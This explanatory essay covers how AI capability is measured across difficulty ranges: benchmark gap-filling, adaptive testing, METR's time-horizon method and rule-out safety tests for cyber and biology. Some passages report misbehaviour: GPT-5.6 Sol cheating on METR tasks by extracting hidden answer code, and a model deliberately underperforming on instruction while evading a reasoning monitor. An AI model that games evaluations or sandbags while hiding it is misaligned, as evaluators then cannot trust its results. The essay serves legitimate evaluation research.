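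Another check by Sun and colleagues gives some idea of how irregular real curves are. For each model, they took pairs of items and counted how often the model did worse on the item that was easier overall. The rate was 9% on AIME26, 21% on HumanEval and 29% on BBH-5, all within the 30% they accepted. Chance accounts for some of these reversals, especially between items of nearly equal difficulty that each model attempted only four times. Still, individual models clearly follow the overall difficulty order much less closely on BBH-5 than on AIME26.

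### Gaps at the ends and between benchmarks

The rescaling gives every benchmark an item at 0 and an item at 1, so the method never finds a gap at either end. A benchmark made entirely of olympiad problems could have excellent coverage by this measure, since its easiest problem counts as difficulty 0.

The rescaling also depends on the easiest and hardest items. If the difficulties run from −2 to 2 before rescaling and the largest gap is 0.4, the rescaled gap is 0.10. Adding a very hard item at 4 shrinks that gap to 0.07, even though the items around it haven't changed. It also creates a new gap of 0.33 just below the added item.

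For a developer who combines several benchmarks, the most important gaps may lie between them, and rescaling each benchmark separately hides those gaps too. MATH-500 and AIME26 each run from 0 to 1, but the hardest item in MATH-500 could be well below the easiest in AIME26, or the two ranges could overlap almost completely. To find out, the evaluator has to link the benchmarks on one scale, and the data for this already exist because the same 12 models took all 21 non-agentic benchmarks. A joint fit would show whether the difficulty ranges meet, provided that enough of the 12 models score well away from 0% and 100% on both the hardest items of the easier benchmark and the easiest items of the harder one.

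### Writing new items for a gap

BenchFill, Sun and colleagues' method for filling gaps, uses a language model to rewrite existing questions. The target difficulty is the midpoint of the largest gap. In each round, BenchFill takes the four known items closest to the target and has the model write four variants of each. It also shows the model up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties, some easier than the target and some harder.

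GPT-5.4 checks the answer to each variant. The 12 reference models then attempt the valid variants, and the program finds the difficulty for each one that best fits their results, holding the models' abilities fixed. The next round starts from the variants near the target difficulty. The search stops when a variant is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. Human experts then review the final choice. On the AIME, filling one gap could require up to 128 variants and about 49,000 answers from the reference models.

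Sun and colleagues used BenchFill to add three items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by an average of 32.67%. A simpler method, with the same number of rewrites but no feedback or nearby examples, reduced it by 17.52%. Placing every item exactly at the midpoint of the largest remaining gap would have reduced it by 35.06%, so BenchFill came close to the best possible result for three insertions.

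The selected items missed their target difficulties by only 0.005 on average, but the misses would probably be larger if difficulty were estimated again from new runs. The program chose items whose estimated difficulty was close to the target, and the 0.005 average is based on those same estimates.

The new items also closely resemble the old ones. One original question asks how many white rooks can share an 8 × 8 chessboard with 6 black rooks under certain rules. The rewritten version has a 9 × 9 board and 7 black rooks, and its estimated difficulty is 0.886 instead of 0.864. A model that solves one will probably solve the other by the same method, so the second question adds less evidence than an unrelated question of the same difficulty would.

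An experiment in the appendix bears on whether an improvement can really hide in a gap. Sun and colleagues lightly fine-tuned three models so that each improved around one gap in an AIME benchmark, then ran every question 32 times before and after. The last column below follows from the two gains by arithmetic:

| Benchmark and model | Gain on the original 30 questions | Gain with one BenchFill question added | Extra successes on the added question |
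|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.10 points | 2.42 points | 23 of 32 runs |
| AIME25, Phi-4 | 1.04 points | 3.73 points | 27 of 32 runs |
| AIME26, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 points | 3.43 points | 32 of 32 runs |

None of the three gains was statistically significant on the original questions, but all three were significant when the added question was included. Llama went from never solving that question to always solving it, while its results on the other 30 barely changed. The one-parameter formula can't produce such a change, so the theorem also applies to curves that real models produce.

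But nearly all of the detected gain in each case comes from a single question, so the experiment doesn't show that the models improved over an interval of difficulty. A jump from 0 to 32 successes looks more like learning one type of problem. We would need several unrelated questions of the same difficulty to distinguish the two explanations.

BenchFill adds items at difficulties that had none, and the evaluator can give these items to the model to help find a dip. One item per gap is enough to make a dip visible in principle. Sun and colleagues have also released larger versions of four competition benchmarks. AMC23 grows from 40 to 80 questions, and the three AIME sets grow from 30 each to between 50 and 53.

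### Item maps

An *item map*, or Wright map, is a simpler way to see where the items are. It is a chart that places test-takers by ability on the left of a single vertical scale and items by difficulty on the right. School testing has long used such maps. For example, *Development of a test in German language* (2022) describes a 20-item physics test for middle-school pupils whose map showed good coverage in the middle and gaps at both ends.

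In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and repair formal proofs. They drew item maps for parts of the benchmark. On one proof-checking task, most items have difficulties between about −0.45 and 0.49. Only a couple are below −0.9 and a handful are above 1.2, so the weakest and strongest models have few items near their level.

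Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure how well a task covers a band of abilities by comparing the information it gives about that band with what it would give if every item's difficulty were at the middle of the band. The proof-checking task reaches 93% of that maximum for abilities from −0.7 to 0.7, but only 21% from −1.9 to −0.6.

The map for a proof-writing task has only four items between about 1.5 and 2.0, then more than 60 in the next row up. A gap like this can come from a lack of models at that level as well as a lack of items. GPT-5.2 has an ability of 1.58 on this task, and the only stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is at 3.27. Problems that only Gemini solves have the same record, so the formula gives them similar difficulties even if some are much harder than others. A different set of models could spread them out.

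The maps also leave out some items. Before fitting, Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed those that every model solved or every model failed, because such items don't help to separate the models. Readers would need those items to know whether a task covers the easy end of the difficulty range.

Even a complete map can mix different kinds of difficulty. In one group of proof-writing tasks, success depended so much on the type of problem that Arkoudas and Batzoglou doubted a single ability could explain it and fitted a separate formula for each type. On the map for one type, 13 of the 24 models are clustered at the bottom, where there are no items at their level.

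An item map shows where a dip in a model's performance could go unnoticed, but not whether there is one, because it represents each model by a single ability level and doesn't display which items the model got wrong. An evaluator can look up those errors, but only on items the benchmarks include.

### Choosing the next item from the model's answers

Adaptive tests try to find a test-taker's ability with as few items as possible by giving a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and slope of each item in six benchmarks. To test a new model, their program repeatedly picks the item that gives the most information at the model's currently estimated ability. An item's information is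 p × (1 − p) times the square of its slope, where p is the model's probability of solving it, so the best items are steep ones that the model should solve about half the time.

The method was tested on six models at many stages of training. Its estimates were checked by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another meant to test the same capability. With 10 items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on 10 random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1. The method can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. In one training run, this took about 20 items early on and over 80 midway through.

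Adaptive choice locates ability efficiently but is poorly suited to finding dips, because the program avoids the items that would reveal them. With a slope of 1, an item 4 units below the model's ability gives only a fourteenth as much information as one at that level. The program will therefore give a strong model few easy items after the opening ones.

If the model fails an easy item, its estimated ability hardly changes. Fifty well-matched items with slopes of 1 provide 12.5 units of information, so changing one right answer to a wrong one lowers the estimate by about 1/12.5, or 0.08 units. The reported ability doesn't show that the wrong answer was surprising.

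The program also rarely picks items that many strong models fail and many weak ones solve, because these items have a low slope. This is often an advantage, since such items tend to have wrong answer keys. On MMLU, a 100-item test contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled items when Hofmann and colleagues' program chose the items, and 0.75 when they were chosen at random. But a sound item can show the same pattern if stronger models really do share a weakness, and the program would avoid that item too.

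Adaptive selection also can't fill gaps, because it only chooses from existing items. The items that none of the 102 models solved all have effectively the same maximum estimated difficulty, so the program has no basis for ordering them once a better model reaches them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the difficulties with newer models.

### Generating items near the 50% point

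*Dynamic Boundary Evaluation* adds new items when the existing ones run out. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) describe it in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* and apply it to four behaviours, including following instructions with constraints and resisting pressure to agree with the user. They build a difficulty scale for each behaviour by having nine reference models each attempt every item 40 times. A new model first takes an adaptive test on these items.

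If its ability is outside the range of the reference models, a search program writes new items. It combines a basic request with up to three complications, such as a length limit, and measures how often the model succeeds. Each combination earns a reward of

1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|,

which is 1 for an item the model passes half the time and 0 for one it always passes or always fails. The program then favours the requests and complications that have earned high rewards. The reference models attempt the new items too, which places them on the existing scale.

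That last step becomes less reliable as the new model's lead over the reference models grows. If an item is 5 units above the best reference model, that model has a 0.7% chance of passing it. The chance that it fails all of 40 attempts is about three in four, and the results then show only that the item is very hard. The search can therefore find the new model's 50% point without showing how far up the scale it is.

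Coverage below the 50% point depends on which items Wang and colleagues keep. They keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Under the one-parameter formula, the difficulty of such an item is within 1.4 units of that model's ability. If two neighbouring reference models are more than 2.8 units apart, this rule leaves part of the difficulty range between them without any items.

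They also explain that the rule removes an item that eight reference models always pass and one always fails. Their reason, that such results don't determine the item's difficulty, is sound for building a scale. But for someone looking for dips, this might be the most interesting item in the collection, because one model consistently fails something that is easy for all the others.

Like adaptive choice, this method locates a model's ability. It extends the scale upward or downward when the model's ability falls outside it, but it doesn't then check the easier difficulties, where a range claim implies that the model should almost always succeed.

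### Testing directly for a dip

To look for a dip, an evaluator has to give the model items across the whole range and compare its results in each part with what its overall ability predicts. To find unexpected failures, *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a map-like space to the one-parameter formula and gives every model and item a position in it. A model does worse than its ability predicts on items far from its own position. Two models with the same overall performance can therefore differ on particular groups of items, though these groups may have little to do with difficulty. The method also needs the model's answers to those items, so it can't detect failures in a gap in coverage.

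A simple count can also detect a dip in performance. Suppose the formula predicts 95% success in some interval, but the model solves only 60% of the items there. The evaluator gives the model ten unrelated items from that interval and investigates if it solves seven or fewer. This catches the dip 83% of the time, and a model with no dip triggers an investigation about 1% of the time.

Dividing the scale into 20 such intervals takes 200 items. The enlarged AIME benchmarks have 50 to 53, or between two and three per interval on average. With 20 checks, a model with no dip has about a one in five chance of triggering at least one investigation, so the evaluator should test the model on fresh items before concluding that it has a weakness.

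## METR's time horizon: three task sets joined into one range

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known attempt to join separate difficulty bands into one range. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters rely heavily on the chart of these horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

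METR wanted to follow progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of 2025. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark had questions easy enough to register GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore combined three sets of tasks. METR enlarged the collection in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1:

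| Task set | Human time per task (2025) | Tasks, 2025 | Tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps in software work) | 1–30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST (varied software tasks) | 1 minute–30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research engineering) | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

One SWAA task asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Longer tasks in the collection include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 (8 hours). For the new version, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. It generally removed or revised a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat.

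### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The three sets share no tasks, so METR puts them on one scale by measuring how long people take to do the tasks. One reason to use time is that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed rating of 8 hours each.

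The average completion time excludes failed attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 on the SWAA tasks. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that the successful people finished in about two hours, and a skilled person given two hours might well fail it. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

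When METR has no usable human times for a task, an expert estimates its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with estimated lengths at 29%, or about 66 of 228. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, so 84% of these long tasks have estimated lengths, compared with about 20% of shorter tasks.

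Measured times are noisy too. In modelling notes published in March 2026, METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The measured time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors and the regular maintainers of METR's code fix the same issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's scale is closer to the contractors' times because the people it hires start each task with little context.

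Tasks that take humans longer are, on average, harder for AI. Across the models in the 2025 paper, average success fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with an R² of about 0.8. But Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

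Kwa and colleagues also saw a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks, which start at one minute. A SWAA task is a single step and may be a multiple-choice question, while an HCAST task requires the model to do some work on a computer. Part of the jump could therefore come from the change in the kind of task, which human completion time doesn't measure.

*BRIDGE* (2026) objects to the cost of the method, because every new benchmark needs its own study of how long people take to complete the tasks. It proposes estimating task difficulty from models' results and then calibrating those estimates to human completion times.

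### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempts each task several times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve of this form:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the logistic formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from models' answers. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most likely. Similar tasks are grouped into families, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

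When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Solving it for any other success rate p gives

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1. For 80% success, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 0.25 × 120, or 30 minutes. The 90% horizon is 13 minutes and the 99% horizon is 73 seconds. If the slope is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 120 minutes, but the 80% horizon drops to 7.5 minutes because 0.25 is squared.

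The logistic shape of the curve is an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, calls the logistic curve convenient but says it doesn't describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. The paper also tries a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of failure. With a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, that curve puts the 80% horizon at 39 minutes. The two curves ranked the models similarly on those problems, so the choice of curve matters less for comparing models than for deciding how long a task a model can do reliably.

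### Where the tasks are thin

Each doubling of human time covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so tasks per doubling is a fair measure of coverage. METR gives the number of tasks that take at least 8 hours, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five take 16 hours or more. The other counts below follow by subtraction, assuming that SWAA and HCAST have kept the ranges they had in 2025:

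| Human time | Tasks | Tasks per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 seconds | 66 | 13 |
| 1 minute to under 8 hours | 131 | 15 |
| 8 to under 16 hours | 26 | 26 |
| 16–30 hours | 5 | 5 or 6 |

Nothing lies between 30 seconds and one minute, and nothing lies above 30 hours.

The middle of the range has many tasks, but too few per doubling to show that a model is highly reliable there. Showing 90% success at 95% confidence takes 29 independent tasks without a failure, and the middle averages about half that many per doubling, up from about ten in the 2025 version. Some doublings must have fewer than the average, and the tasks aren't fully independent because all 228 come from about 80 families.

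The 8-to-16-hour range appears to have the best coverage, but this depends on uncertain task lengths. Five of its 26 tasks are the RE-Bench tasks with their fixed rating, and most of the others have estimated times. With an estimate that is off by a factor of 4, a task listed at 12 hours could take 3. METR thinks the times for most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

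Repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so a model's results on the five tasks above 16 hours provide only about five independent observations. A model that can solve exactly half of all tasks this long, and fails the rest every time, would solve at least four out of five randomly drawn tasks about 19% of the time.

### How the curve crosses the thin stretches

The curve has only two parameters for each model, so every result affects the predicted success rate at every task length. It gives a success rate for 45-second tasks and for 100-hour tasks, even though the suite contains neither. It also can't show success dipping and then recovering, because the formula only allows success to fall as tasks get longer.

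Failing short tasks can therefore lengthen a model's horizon. If a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on very short tasks, a few failures there are extremely unlikely under that curve, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. This lowers predicted success on short tasks but raises it on long ones. With so few long tasks to constrain the curve, the 50% point moves to a longer task length.

METR demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Leaving out the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that caused these shifts are probably mostly on HCAST tasks of 1 to 15 minutes.

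A handful of long tasks can have an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, including all of RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%. METR traced this drop almost entirely to RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this kind of optimisation work. The model may be much better at RE-Bench's kind of task than at other tasks of the same length.

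Changing the suite had similar effects. With Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### What happened at the top

Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of at least 8 hours, from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which caused a ceiling effect. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. David Rein of METR publicly called the measurement "extremely noisy".

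METR's intervals come from resampling the task families, tasks and attempts. They therefore reflect luck in which tasks the suite contains, but not errors in the task lengths or in the shape of the curve. METR's March notes show how much such choices matter for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
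| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The adjustment for noise is very uncertain. METR adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon moves, and extrapolates back to zero noise. A cruder check, counting every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours, lowers recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

METR also found a mistake in its program. Until March 2026, the program penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too flat. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

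In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. On the same day, it warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

The next attempt failed because of cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable. A 270-hour horizon is nine times the length of the longest task, which is 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, the model would still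 succeed on 79% of 30-hour tasks, so the 50% point would be an extrapolation.

By September, METR was relying on other evidence. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release (METR, 2026). One was a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested conceptual arguments.

METR has since extended the range upward. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented newer evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

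The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the range, but estimated lengths reintroduce noise. Open-ended tasks also differ in kind from the older ones, so if models fail them more often, an evaluator can't tell from human completion time alone whether the cause is their length or the judgement they require.

### The dispute over the curve

METR concedes that it needs more long tasks. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. The shortest tasks are of little use for testing current models, but Kwa and colleagues included them to measure models released before 2023.

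Whether the logistic curve is the right choice is harder to settle. METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves with a small permanent chance of failure and several that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR replies to critics that these results generally stay inside its published intervals. This is true, but it is only a modest defence because the intervals can be wide, with one running from 5 to 66 hours.

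To compare the curves, METR removed one task family at a time, refitted each curve, and checked its predictions for the missing family. The curve that predicted best gives every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope beats METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Their predictions improved further when they replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log human time with a flexible one, also shared by all the models. METR's own flexible curves had predicted no better than the logistic, probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each model and had too little data for each.

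This is good evidence that the standard curve has the wrong shape in places, especially between 2 and 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian's curve, like the standard one, can only fall as human time increases. It can be nearly flat in that stretch, but it can't test whether success ever rises. Two of METR's alternatives, a local regression and a rolling average, do allow success to rise.

METR's strongest reply is that Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the rate at which horizons grow than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports them. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the task suite affected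 the trend more, reducing the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. A fairly steady trend helps forecasters but not someone who needs to know what one model can reliably do, because that depends on the model's own horizon.

### Why a 50% horizon doesn't certify shorter tasks

A reader who hears that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon could easily assume that it can be trusted with a one-hour task. METR's notes imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Together, the two horizons give a slope of about 0.6, and the fitted curve then predicts these success rates:

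| Human time | Predicted success, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |

On this curve, a range claim at 90% extends only to tasks of about 18 minutes, one fortieth of the headline figure. The 18-minute limit is a prediction from an assumed curve, and a different curve could raise it considerably, since other reasonable curves put the 80% horizon up to twice as high. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was smaller for the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter.

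METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks.

The success rate at a given task length is also an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. That range includes the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR gives as GPT-5's 50% horizon. A user can't tell from the 50% figure whether their task is one that GPT-5 never solves, however many attempts it gets.

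Results from real work vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often the company's agents completed its own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | Success, March | Success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, as on METR's suite, but the kind of work made an even larger difference. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

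*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice. It puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while its projections for current models, based on their scores on a general capability index, are 33 and 41 times as long. Those projections aren't METR measurements. Some of the gap also comes from whose working time is measured. If outside contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might count as 80 minutes to nearly 5 hours on METR's scale. Even an 18-fold difference would explain only part of the 33-fold gap.

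## Difficulty levels in safety tests for cyber and biological capability

Developers and governments also test whether models could do serious harm, such as breaking into protected computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator hopes to show that a model can't do these things, so the inference from difficulty is reversed. Testing the dangerous task itself may be illegal, risky or very slow. In a *rule-out test*, the evaluator instead gives the model an easier task and, if it fails, concludes that it can't do the dangerous one either.

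### What a failed test rules out

If monotonicity holds, a model that completes 10% of the easier tasks completes at most 10% of the dangerous ones. If success on easier tasks can be up to 5 percentage points lower than on harder ones, the limit rises to 15%. If a later model completes 95% of the easier tasks, the same reasoning shows only that it completes at most 95% of the dangerous ones, so the test no longer rules out the dangerous capability. The model may still be far from that capability, but there may be no test of intermediate difficulty to show it.

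The easier task must also depend only on abilities that the dangerous task requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test that didn't meet this condition. Each question listed five candidate proteins but didn't say that only one worked. Astra scored 0%. A model that knew there was exactly one could have scored about 20% by guessing, so the zero probably reflects the missing information as much as Astra's ability in biology. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number from a variable name containing the words "single true". OpenAI has retired the test.

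A rule-out test also requires the model's full effort. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the developer may lose a range claim, but in a safety test a dangerous model will look safe. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbagged its real safety tests, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

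### The UK institute's cyber levels

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's short cyber exercises have four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In each exercise, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag".

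AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of attempts at expert-level cyber exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed more than 85% of the apprentice exercises, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The lower levels therefore can't rule out much dangerous capability in any of these models.

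Success rates on the four levels don't form a single curve, because AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on the lower two levels and up to 50 million on the upper two. This 20-fold higher limit may make a model's drop in performance at the upper levels look smaller than it would under equal limits.

AISI also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then calculates a time horizon as METR does, but at an 80% success rate. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

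The longest exercise takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. At 95% confidence, six successes out of six are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on tasks of this length. Six tasks are too few to certify that the models are reliable, and these results can't rule out that the models have more advanced capabilities.

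AISI keeps the token limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, since it is the same for every model. But it would be a poor choice for a rule-out test, because a model that fails with 2.5 million tokens might succeed with 100 million.

### A sequence of steps is a separate band

Each exercise tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack takes many steps. If every step has to succeed, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the sequence is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for each step. With 32 steps, it falls quickly:

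| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

A model can therefore reach a 90% pass mark on every kind of step and almost never finish the whole sequence.

AISI built a test of such a sequence called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

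The way success rates multiply across steps helps explain how Mythos Preview could do so much better here while scoring about the same as its rivals on apprentice exercises. If all steps are equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, an average of 16 completed steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. On a test of 100 single steps, that difference would mean about two more correct answers, which could easily be lost in random variation. Over 32 steps, the same difference raises the chance of finishing from 21% to 46%.

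Real steps vary in difficulty, and models can often try again after a mistake. A model with an 80% chance of success at each step would finish a 32-step sequence less than once in a thousand attempts. If it could try each step up to three times, with independent results, it would finish about 77% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't predict performance on a sequence from single-step results without also knowing how much mistakes set the model back.

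The networks in AISI's simulations had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It expects undefended networks to become so easy that they no longer distinguish the most capable models from one another, and it is building defended ones.

A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. A newer version of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, so the first failure did not rule out the capability in the next version.

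### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has the same problem, with the added difficulty that a person has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked on a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

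Only 5.2% of the people with language models (about four) and 6.6% of those without (about five) completed the full sequence. The group with language models did better on four of the five single tasks. The largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial could easily have missed a large effect on completion of the full sequence because the completion rates in both groups were so close to zero, so the result does not show that the models gave no help. If access to a model had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time.

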